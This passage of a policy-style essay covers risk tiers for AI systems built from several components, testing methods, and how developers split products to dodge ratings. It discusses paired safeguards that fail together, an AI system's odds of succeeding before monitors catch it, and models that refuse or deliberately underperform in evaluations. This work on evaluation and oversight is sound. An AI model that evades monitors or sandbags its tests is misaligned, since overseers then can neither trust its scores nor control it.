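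Testing the components in pairs would not reveal the problem either, because the capability appears only when all three are present. The model and the sandbox get one checked attempt, which works 5% of the time. The model and the job runner produce 60 attacks but cannot identify which one to submit, so they also succeed 5% of the time. The sandbox and the job runner have no attack to try.

### Two requirements for a composition rule

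A good rule should be monotonic, meaning that adding a component that widens what the system can do must not lower its tier. Averages are not monotonic. A tier-3 model combined with four tier-1 utilities has an average of 1.4, which rounds to tier 1, so a developer could lower a dangerous system's tier by adding harmless components. The highest-tier rule is monotonic, and so are sums, as long as no component has negative points. *AURA* (2025), a framework that scores an agent's actions by weighted addition, lists monotonicity as an advantage of its method.

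The requirement allows for safety filters, which narrow what a system can do and may properly lower its tier. Measured scores also need some care, because an extra component can worsen performance, as extra agents did on planning tasks. If users can switch the new component off, the evaluator should use the better of the scores with and without it.

A rule should also be independent of division, meaning that a system gets the same tier whether its developer presents it as one component or as ten. The highest-tier rule lacks this property, so developers can evade it by splitting. It puts the break-in system in tier 3 if the developer sells it as one product, but in tier 1 if the developer sells it as three. Adding tier numbers has the opposite problem, because dividing a system raises its tier. A spell checker is in tier 1 as a single program but in tier 3 as three modules, so the rule penalises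 ordinary modular engineering.

### Why component tiers are not enough

No rule that uses only component tiers can be independent of division. To see why, suppose a second system has a currency converter instead of the sandbox. The converter is also in tier 1, and this system breaks into 5% of the computers. Let f be any rule that uses only component tiers, and assume that a single component keeps its own tier, so f(3) = 3 and f(1) = 1.

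> System with the sandbox, as one product: tier 3, so f(1, 1, 1) must equal f(3) = 3
>
> System with the converter, as one product: tier 1, so f(1, 1, 1) must equal f(1) = 1

The rule can't assign tier 3 to one system and tier 1 to another when their three components have the same tiers. The assumption about single components is needed to exclude a rule that puts everything in tier 3, which would be useless even though its results wouldn't depend on how a system is divided. Even a rule based on exact test scores instead of tiers couldn't tell the two systems apart, because the sandbox and the converter both score exactly 0% alone.

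A rule can avoid this problem if it uses what the components do. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents a system as a set of capabilities with rules of the form "if all of these are present, that becomes available". A set is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability. The smallest counterexample to component-by-component checking has two capabilities that are each safe alone and one rule by which they together produce a forbidden third. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. This is monotonicity again, and it holds because nothing in the model can take a capability away. For the same reason, the model can't represent a filter.

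A rater can therefore keep a list of dangerous combinations, put the capabilities of all the components into one set, and check whether that set contains any combination on the list. For the break-in system, the entry would be "writes attacks, verifies attacks, repeats automatically". The result doesn't depend on how the developer divides the system, because moving a capability from one product to another leaves the combined set unchanged.

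The method is only as reliable as the list, though. Real raters don't know every rule, and even if they did, no known method can quickly decide in all cases whether a given set is a smallest unsafe combination. Spera shows that this problem is coNP-complete. The model also treats a capability as present or absent, so it can't distinguish a 5% success rate from a 95% one.

Joint dependencies are common in practice. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. The figure doesn't measure how often such steps are dangerous. Spera works for Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, but readers can quickly check the three-element counterexample themselves.

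### Rules in published frameworks

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a voluntary scheme for companies that build their own AI agents. ARC scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, data sensitivity and reversibility, and a 3 on any dimension puts the agent in tier 3. One example in the paper, a decision-support tool, averages only 1.42 but is in tier 3 because it handles regulated data. ARC also calculates an average, but under the published definitions the average never decides the tier. The average can reach 1.5, the boundary for tier 2, only if some dimension scores at least 2, and that score already puts the agent in tier 2.

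Under ARC, a multi-agent system takes the tier of its highest-rated agent. Liu and colleagues reason that a high-risk agent can spread its effects to low-risk ones. That reasoning doesn't account for new capabilities that agents gain by working together, so three tier-1 agents stay in tier 1 whatever they can do as a group. A rater can get a better answer from the same rubric by scoring the assembled system as if it were one agent. For example, the break-in system makes its 60 attempts with no human oversight, and fully autonomous operation scores 3 under ARC. Liu and colleagues list multi-agent systems as future work, so the current rule is probably a placeholder.

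Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers that determine who may use a system. A system takes the highest tier indicated by any of four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and usage and safety. These axes describe the system rather than its components, so splitting it doesn't lower its tier if the rater scores the whole. Toh and Jain warn that an evaluation of a model doesn't carry over to merged versions or to agents built around it.

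Toh and Jain's rule underrates systems whose risks multiply. A system near the top of tier 2 for capability, autonomy and consequences stays in tier 2, even though they say that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse. They sensibly treat training compute as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The CENTRY model adds risks together. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a system's risk between its data, its hardware and its models, and compare the total with a budget:

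> R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(models) ≤ B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models)

They include any interaction between components in the three shares. CENTRY infers the shares by monitoring a deployed system, so the shares can reflect an interaction once it has affected the system's behaviour. Before the components have run together, there is no such behaviour to observe, and a rater who adds up shares taken from each component's separate use will leave the interaction out.

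The condition also compares only totals. With a budget of 3 points for each component, shares of 1, 1 and 6 pass, even though the models' share of 6 is twice their allowance. Banerjee and Raju call the three-part version a restricted first approximation and allow extra terms for tools and interactions. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) goes further, stating that risk in a distributed system "is not additive" and that a rule for combining it has to capture how the components depend on each other.

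A scheme for banks deals with long lists of tools that inflate an agent's score. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score an agent as

> R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × min(tool points, 20)

The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from raising the tier. An agent with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, well below the 15.2 needed to leave the lowest tier. But an agent with the same impact and autonomy and four tools that irreversibly execute trades, at five points each, also reaches the cap and scores 9.2. That agent is supposed to receive a higher impact rating, so its score depends on whether someone judged impact with all the tools connected.

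Narayanan and Nagaraj also track dependencies between agents. If one agent fails its tests, the scheme blocks every agent downstream of it. In a simulation of 17 agents, a single failure blocked six others. But if every agent passes, the connections add nothing to any score. Narayanan and Nagaraj describe how agents can all pass their own tests and still produce an unintended outcome together, but their formula doesn't cover this case.

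### How car makers split a safety requirement

Car makers already have a rule that allows lower ratings for the parts of a system. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and its ninth part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), deals with dividing requirements and analysing dependent failures. Engineers first identify what could go wrong in the whole system, then rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. Each hazard gets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or a rating of QM (ordinary quality management) if it falls below A.

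*Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, explains the arithmetic. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. If a hazard can arise only when two independent and different components both fail, the components can share its level, provided their numbers add up to at least the hazard's number. For example, a level D requirement can become two level B requirements, because 2 + 2 = 4. A component that can cause the hazard alone must keep level D.

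*ASIL Decomposition* (D'Ambrosio and Debouk, 2013) gives the example of a wheel slowed by both an electric motor and a friction brake. Braking is lost completely only if both fail, so they can share the requirement to prevent that. Either one can apply the wrong force by itself, so they can't share the requirement to brake correctly. On an illustrative cost scale, a level D component costs 50 and a level B component costs 20, so two Bs are cheaper than one D. AI risk tiers create a similar incentive to split systems. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who helped develop the ISO 26262 standard, report that engineers have applied decomposition in ways that don't always match its intent.

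The main protection against abuse is that the original level applies by default. Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that if the developer can't assign the divided requirements to sufficiently independent components, each one inherits the original level. A split without evidence of independence therefore doesn't lower the level.

Machine learning makes that evidence harder to provide. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes an emergency braking system with separate radar, camera and lidar channels, each based on neural networks trained on independent data. The car brakes if two of the three channels request it. ISO 26262 allows a lower level only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself, and the learned channels are too uncertain to meet it alone. All three therefore keep the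 original level despite the redundancy. The paper describes this as a limitation of the standard.

As in this approach, AI raters could fix the level of the whole system first and give no reduction unless the developer proves that the components are independent. The addition applies to AI only where components act as safeguards. If a filter blocks attack code and a monitor stops suspicious runs, an attack has to get past both, and a developer may ask for a lower tier for that reason. The addition does not apply to capability, because harm from the break-in system requires all three components to work, whereas harm in the car requires both to fail.

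### Why a shared base model usually breaks independence

A duplicate is a poor safeguard against a design error. In a review of failures shared by several pieces of software, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recall the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket whose two navigation units had identical hardware and software. The active unit shut down when a number grew too large for it to handle, but the backup had already shut down moments earlier for the same reason.

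Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the mathematics for a model that writes code and another that checks it, and the same formula fits two safeguards. Let b and t be their chances of failing on a particular case:

> P(both fail) = average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

The covariance is positive if both safeguards tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. Now suppose all the misses occur in the hardest fifth of attacks, where each safeguard independently misses half. Then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, get past both. Ghanem proposes reporting the ratio of the actual rate to the rate expected if failures were independent. The ratio is 5 in this example and 1 for independent safeguards.

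Experiments with copies of one model show strong dependence. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer the same questions, and found a correlation of 0.70 between their errors. They convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

> N(effective) = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

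With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, the result is about 1.4, and further copies barely raise it because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them give about 2.2. The questions came from a benchmark of popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the effect. But the correlation also rose from 0.56 to 0.80 when another model of the same size went through preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters prefer. Most commercial models go through some form of this training, so part of the dependence comes from how developers train them, not only from the questions.

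Components from different vendors may not fail independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures probably overstate how much the models share flaws, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

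Exam questions avoid that problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable checker could make the group much more accurate. Correlated errors weaken safeguards but don't rule out a gain in capability.

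*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a shared developer, a shared architecture and similar size as factors associated with similar errors. Ghanem adds training data, which often overlaps between vendors, and the software around the models. A rater should therefore ask for measurements of how often the components fail together, rather than accept a list of suppliers.

Ghanem says that conventional programs and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) similarly recommends that an investment system built from many agents use several base models and add ordinary optimisation programs. Ghanem's wider claim, that models which build, defend and attack software fail together across all three roles, is still a hypothesis.

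### Privacy budgets, where a sum works

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics with random noise, so that including or leaving out one person's record changes the results very little. It is established enough for NIST, the US standards agency, to have issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). A query has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible answers,

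> P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S)

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Across 20 such queries, these factors multiply to at most e^2.0, or about 7.4, which is a total privacy loss of at most 2.0. This holds even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

The total loss does not depend on how the queries are divided among products. Twenty queries through one product and five through each of four products both give at most 2.0, provided someone keeps a single account of all queries on the same people. Four vendors with separate accounts would each record 0.5. If no person is covered by more than one query, the loss for any one person is only 0.1, so the highest-value rule is correct.

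Addition works because each query's bound holds whatever else the analyst knows, including the answers to all the other queries. A component's test score doesn't come with such a guarantee. For example, the sandbox scored 0% alone but raised the success rate of the system it joined from 5% to 95%. To add AI ratings in the same way, evaluators would need a limit on how much a component could contribute to any system, and none of the frameworks above has one.

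Failure rates can also be added, which gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one component fails, whether or not the failures are independent. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) uses this "union bound" to estimate rare but large losses in chains of agents. In the earlier example of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the bound is a 50% failure rate, compared with about 40% if the errors are independent. A budget is therefore reasonable for error rates and disclosures of personal data, but not for what a system can achieve.

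### Paper rules as a floor that triggers testing

A rule applied to documents can't prove that a composed system belongs in a low tier, but it can show that the system belongs in at least a certain tier. The highest component tier is a good starting point, because a system can usually do whatever its strongest component can. A developer who says that users can't reach that component's full abilities is really asking for a narrower scope and has to show that the limit holds. The rater should then score the whole system on axes such as autonomy and consequences, and raise the floor if any axis indicates a higher tier. With F for the floor,

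> T = max(F, measured tier)

If F is already the top tier, the rater doesn't need a test to set the tier. Otherwise, any of these findings should trigger one:

- The components' combined capabilities include an entry on the list of dangerous combinations.
- One component can judge results and another can order a new attempt.
- A component runs code or takes irreversible actions on the basis of another's output.
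- The tier numbers add up to more than the scheme's budget.
- The proposed tier relies on two safeguards that share a base model, and nobody has measured how often they fail together.

Triggers can be sensitive, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary test, while a wrong tier imposes or removes duties for as long as the product is on sale. Adding tier numbers was a bad way to rate the system with the currency converter, but it is acceptable as a trigger. That system would score 5% on the test and stay in tier 1. The same trigger would send the system with the sandbox for testing, where it would score 95% and move to tier 3.

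A developer could try to avoid the sum by merging components before the rating. The merged component would need its own rating, which requires testing the combination. Until someone runs a test that a trigger requires, the rater should record the result as "at least tier 1, not tested as a whole", so that nobody later mistakes the minimum tier for a test result.

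## Testing the assembled system

There is little official guidance on how to test a composed system. NIST invited comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for testing language models. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes AI agents because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffold design and the isolated environment in which a test runs. A rater therefore has to assemble a procedure from what evaluators do in practice.

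### The procedure

1. Fix the configuration. Record the version of every model, the scaffold's code and settings, the standing instructions and the connected data, and change nothing until the test ends. This should be the configuration that customers will get.
2. List the tools and permissions. Note what each component can read, change, send or spend. Test with the widest permissions a customer can grant, even if the default is narrower.
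3. Set budgets for time and inference: hours, tokens, attempts and money per task. They should be at least as large as the expected users could afford.
4. Elicit. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out the best performance a system can give. Improve the prompts, tools and scaffold on practice tasks until further work stops raising the score.
5. Measure. Run the system on new tasks, with the number of trials decided in advance. If the test software crashes, repair it and repeat the trial, because a crash says nothing about the system's ability.
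6. Compare the result with the tier threshold, using the upper end of the estimate and adding a safety margin.

The break-in system from the previous section shows why settings matter. If attempts are independent and the system keeps to its limit of 60 per computer, a code model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts would break into 6% of the test computers, which is tier 1. If customers can raise the limit to 600, it would break into 45%, which is tier 2, so the evaluator should test at 600.

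Someone should also set the threshold before anyone sees the scores. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first decide the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the system's real failure rate. Aviation works this way, with a limit of one failure per billion hours for flight control. Levy and Perl's test adds random disturbances to the inputs and doesn't measure deliberate attacks, so a rating for misuse needs testers who try to cause harm.

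When a system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, as in hiring, a weak test score can't lower the tier, but testing can still show whether a component influences decisions. For example, the evaluator can run a few hundred past applications through the recruitment product with the interview summariser on and then off, and count how many hiring recommendations change.

### How much elicitation changes the score

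According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for providers of systemic-risk models calls for elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers and the context in which people will use the model. Evaluators can adapt the inference budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, or fine-tune the model.

Several recent experiments kept the model fixed and varied the rest of the system. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how larger budgets affect time horizons in hacking tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working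 time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that require searching the web and reading files. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products Claude Code and Codex.

| Model and tasks | What changed | Effect | Source |
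|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, harder assistant tasks | Simple loop to a planner, actor and rater | 56% to 84% | Starace |
| GPT-5.5, same tasks | Worst to best of three scaffolds | About 6 points | Starace |
| Six models, expert exam questions | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 11.9 points on average | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Six models, advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 points on average | McFadyen and colleagues |
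| Six models, software repairs | 16 million to 30 million tokens | 0.3 points on average | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Leading models, hacking tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Time horizon of about 2 to 14 hours | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software tasks | Simple loop to Claude Code | No significant difference | METR |

The largest scaffold effect, a 28-point gap, comes partly from differences in tools. Starace's simple loop had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The gap also leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. AISI's 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve, since the longest task in its test set takes 12 hours.

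METR's result is good evidence that an expensive commercial scaffold doesn't always beat a simple one. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of resampled results, which is close to an even split. But scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds across 18 models and found that a specialised scaffold sometimes reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. An attacker with a fixed budget can use that saving to make more attempts.

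To predict typical performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing with only the scaffold that people will use. To find maximum performance, they recommend testing with several scaffolds and taking the best result. A risk rating needs the second method wherever customers can replace the scaffold.

The evaluator should also give the system whatever feedback it will have in use, such as a sandbox that reports a successful break-in, because feedback can raise the score. On the exam questions, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the 9.3 may be too high for practical use, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right, and a user who can't recognise the right answer gets less. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the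 results on most benchmarks.

Evaluators can check whether their budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score is still rising at the budget limit B:

> growth = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth below one point weak. Because the same runs supply both scores, the numerator is the share of runs that first succeeded in the second half of the budget. With 60 runs, a single late success adds 1.7 points and gives a growth of 5.5, so the measured score is only a lower limit. AISI adds a way to choose the starting budget, because it found that the tokens an agent needs in hacking and software tasks rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below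 30 million tokens.

A test can also be too easy. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest narrow hacking tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens. That result can show that a system is above a threshold but not how far above, so a scheme with a higher tier needs harder tasks.

Scaffolds also affect how safely a model behaves, and the effect doesn't follow a simple pattern. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined "map-reduce" scaffolds, which divide a task among several calls to a model and merge the answers. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), these scaffolds lowered the safety score of Claude Opus by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A safety result for the bare model therefore doesn't carry over to the product.

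### Choosing which combinations to test

A product with 12 components has 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 non-empty subsets. Testing only the 66 pairs would be less work, but it would miss the break-in system, whose capability appears only when three components work together. Three kinds of configuration deserve priority.

The evaluator should first test the product as sold, with every optional component switched on. This test alone may not cover all 4,095 subsets, because adding a component can reduce performance, so a subset may do more than the whole. The evaluator should therefore also test with optional components switched off, including any safety filter that a user can disable.

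The evaluator next tests **likely substitutions**, above all a stronger model in the same slot. Many scaffolds let a customer change the model with one setting, and on ARC-AGI-3 a newer model gained more from a good scaffold than its predecessor did. The evaluator may have to adjust the scaffold for the new model, since a poor score after a substitution may only mean that the model and scaffold don't fit. In Starace's experiment, a scaffold that plans before acting gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its best result on the harder tasks (86%) but gave the small Claude Haiku 4.5 its worst result on the easier ones (22.6%).

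**Pairs that join a skill to the access it needs** are the third group. Skills include writing code, planning and persuading, and forms of access include network connections, passwords, payment accounts and personal records. If three of the 12 components supply skills and four supply access, there are 12 such pairs to test instead of all 66 possible pairs. The evaluator should run each pair inside the product's scaffold, with retries and checks available, to catch cases like the break-in system, whose third component repeats attempts.

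With three substitutions, the plan has 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 configurations. A match on the list of dangerous combinations may add a few more. If the product as sold already reaches the top tier, the evaluator can stop after the first test.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the system fails in every trial. A trial here is one complete run on one task, including all the retries the system allows. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

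> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system fails all 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 4.9%, because a system with a higher rate would fail all 60 less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Result | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| No success in 29 trials | 9.8% |
| No success in 60 trials | 4.9% |
| One success in 60 trials | 7.7% |
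| Two successes in 60 trials | 10.1% |
| No success in 299 trials | 1.0% |
| No success in 2,995 trials | 0.1% |

In the break-in scheme, tier 1 ends at 10%, so a system's bound stays within tier 1 only if the system succeeds no more than once in 60 trials.

What the evaluator counts as a trial matters a great deal. Suppose the code model, tested alone, fails in all 60 single attempts. Its success rate per attempt could still be as high as 4.9%. A model with that rate would succeed 95% of the time if it were connected to a perfect checker and a job runner that allows 60 attempts. The model could therefore fail every test alone and still be part of a system that belongs in the top risk tier.

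The formula also requires independent trials. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 12 mathematics tasks in each feedback condition, for a total of 60 trials per model per condition. If runs on the same task always succeed or fail together, there are only 12 independent results, and 60 failures give a bound of 22%. Running 60 different tasks once each is therefore better than running 12 tasks five times each. If repeats are unavoidable, the evaluator can use a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks, as NIST did in a comparison of 22 language models.

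The bound covers only the configuration tested, on tasks like those in the test. It does not apply to the same system with another model, a larger budget or one more permission. Testing more configurations also raises the chance that at least one 95% bound is wrong. For 20 configurations, the evaluator can use 99.75% bounds to keep that chance to at most 5%. Sixty failures in sixty attempts then give a bound of 9.5% for each configuration, which is just within tier 1.

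A system may also fail a test because a model in it refuses the task or deliberately performs badly. A refusal doesn't show that the model can't do the task, because users may find a way around it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks signatories to give outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety measures and, where available, to its written reasoning. An evaluator who rates a system built on someone else's model should ask for the same access, or record that refusals may have lowered the score.

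### A margin below the threshold

A system that scores just below a threshold may exceed it soon after release, when users find better prompts or buy more computation. The Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it gives no number for the margin. The margin must account for later improvements in capability, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that may fail. Signatories must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

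A rater can estimate the margin for inference. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a doubling adds one percentage point for the system under test, and the rater expects the price of tokens to fall by three quarters before the next rating. The same money will then buy four times as many tokens, which is two doublings, so the margin for inference is two percentage points.

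Gains from scaffolds are harder to predict. Starace's highest figure, a rise from 56% to 84%, can serve as a pessimistic case. It multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 4.1. If a new scaffold did the same for a system whose upper bound is 4.9%, the bound would rise to about 17%, well into tier 2. To stay below 10% after such a gain, the system would need a bound of about 2.6% today, which requires 113 trials without a success. The factor of 4.1 comes from one model on one set of tasks, so comparing scaffolds on the system itself gives better evidence. An evaluator who has already tried several scaffolds and reported the best result should allow only for further improvement.

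Goemans and colleagues also consider forecasts most promising for inference, less so for scaffolds, and least so for restricted data, where even the current effect is hard to measure. For such data, a written condition is less misleading than a number. Evaluators can state that the rating doesn't apply once someone connects, for example, a private collection of software flaws.

An evaluator can also assess a system's expected development along with its present state. METR had concluded in its assessment of GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain severe risks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that the new model was in line with the trend. It estimated that the model completes tasks 2 hours 42 minutes long half the time, but the range was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes. A margin that assumes steady progress has to be at least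 as wide as that uncertainty.

### Safety cases: subsystems first, then interactions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for AI. The developer describes the whole system and where it will operate, lists unacceptable outcomes, and justifies assumptions about the setting, such as the security of the servers. The developer then divides the system into subsystems, shows that none is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and finally shows that interactions between them are unlikely to cause one either.

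A subsystem in this method can be an agent together with the program that monitors it, so its boundaries needn't match the products a company sells. For n subsystems that each have an independent chance p of causing harm, the simplest estimate of the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Clymer and colleagues reject it, partly because developers who notice a failed attempt will respond to it. If they would shut everything down after catching one attempt, the important quantity is the chance that an attempt succeeds before that happens:

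> P(success first) = P(success) / (P(success) + P(caught))

If a system has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9% chance of being caught on each attempt, and it keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is 10%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a system may learn from failures that go unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the system some practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

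To assess interactions between subsystems, the developer looks for harmful strategies that would be easier for several subsystems working together, then estimates whether they could carry out those strategies and whether they would. An evaluator could estimate this collective ability by measuring the quality of the work as the number of AI systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Clymer and colleagues concede that ordinary capability tests may become impractical at that scale. A product with 12 components is small enough to test whole, so its developer has little reason to rely on an argument instead of a test.

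Testing the subsystems first helps a rater because it shows which skills are present, and those skills determine which pairs to try. But success at the fifth step doesn't reduce the work at the sixth, and a developer who splits a product and submits a safety report for each part has completed only the fifth.

Later work fills some gaps in the 2024 method. Goemans and colleagues call for tests of several agents together, since poor coordination, conflict and collusion don't appear when an evaluator tests one model alone. The Code of Practice asks providers to explain their assumptions about how others will build a model into systems, and to monitor their models inside their own products. It also allows one report to cover several models when nobody could understand one model's risk assessment without the others'. The experiments on budgets and scaffolds address another weakness. An argument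 that a system is incapable of harm depends on the testers being about as good as a bad actor at finding a strong scaffold, and in 2024 there was little measurement of how much a better set-up could add.

### Cost and unlimited combinations

Thorough testing is expensive, and the cost could fall on firms whose products turn out to be harmless. In AISI's hacking tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, 60 trials of each of the 16 configurations would cost $9,600, and doing the same for all 4,095 subsets would cost about $2.5 million, excluding staff time in both cases. Even $9,600 is more than the Commission's estimate of €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system to meet the requirements, which excludes verification costs.

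Most products don't need runs of that length. On a benchmark of medical conversations, all six models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. A tool that ranks CVs, like a model in those conversations, gets no reliable feedback on its choices, so an evaluator can probably test it with short runs and use the growth formula to check. Large budgets are worthwhile for hacking and programming, where a system gets feedback on whether an attempt worked.

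The other objection is that no test can be complete, because someone can always connect one more tool, hire a better engineer or pay for more attempts. This objection is correct if the rater has to find the most a system could do under any conditions. Goemans and colleagues describe a more workable question that developers increasingly ask: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The rater specifies an actor, such as a customer with ordinary programming skills, $600 and one week, and tests the combinations this person could build.

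Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A rater who looks only at the success rate can miss how cheap a success is. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average, and a customer with $600 can afford 60 runs. If the runs are independent and success is easy to recognize, that customer has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

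Money may matter more than expertise in such a profile. AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in simulated network attacks by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. METR's work on time horizons provides a rough precedent for engineering effort. According to Starace, the evaluators spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models.

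Goemans and colleagues accept that even this standard may not let a developer foresee everything that later users will achieve. The standard also leaves open which actors to include. The same hacking tool will get a lower rating if the scheme covers only ordinary customers than if it covers criminal groups. The authority that sets the tier thresholds should therefore also specify the actor, budget and time, because a provider that chooses them itself can choose a weak attacker.

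## Finding concealed splits and later recombination

A developer can conceal a split by not telling the assessor that its modules belong together, and a customer who connects separately approved modules a year later may not realise that this matters. Before approval, the assessor can refuse to rate a product until the developer supplies records, but after approval the assessor depends on registers and logs set up in advance.

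### Evidence to request before approval

Five kinds of record can help to show whether separately filed modules work as one system, though each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Record | What suggests one system | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow map, showing what each module receives and sends | One module's output goes straight into another in a format that nothing else reads | Both modules follow a common industry format |
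| Credentials and billing | One access key opens every module and one invoice covers them all | The company has a single account system for everything it sells |
| Marketing | Sales pages or demonstrations present the modules as a set | The company advertises its whole catalogue together |
| Staff | The same engineers maintain the modules and release updates on the same day | The company is small |
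| Filings | The developer submits them together, with the same test data or copied text | A legal deadline was approaching |

The data-flow map matters most, because the Commission's draft treats modules as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. Since the developer draws the map, the assessor should check it against a running copy of the product. Suppose the map shows no link between a CV parser and a ranker. If the assessor uploads 200 CVs and the ranker receives 200 requests within seconds, the map is probably wrong.

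Records that the developer made for another purpose are harder to tailor to a filing. Invoices, support tickets and release notes often date from before anyone thought about risk tiers. If a brochure advertises a product that produces a shortlist from a folder of CVs, but the filing describes a file converter, the assessor can ask the developer to explain the difference.

Several signals may have a single cause. In a company with six employees, the same engineers maintain every product, one system handles all the billing and one person submits all the filings. Together, these facts show little beyond the company's small size. An access key that works only for customers who have bought all four modules is harder to explain innocently and deserves more weight.

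### The removal test

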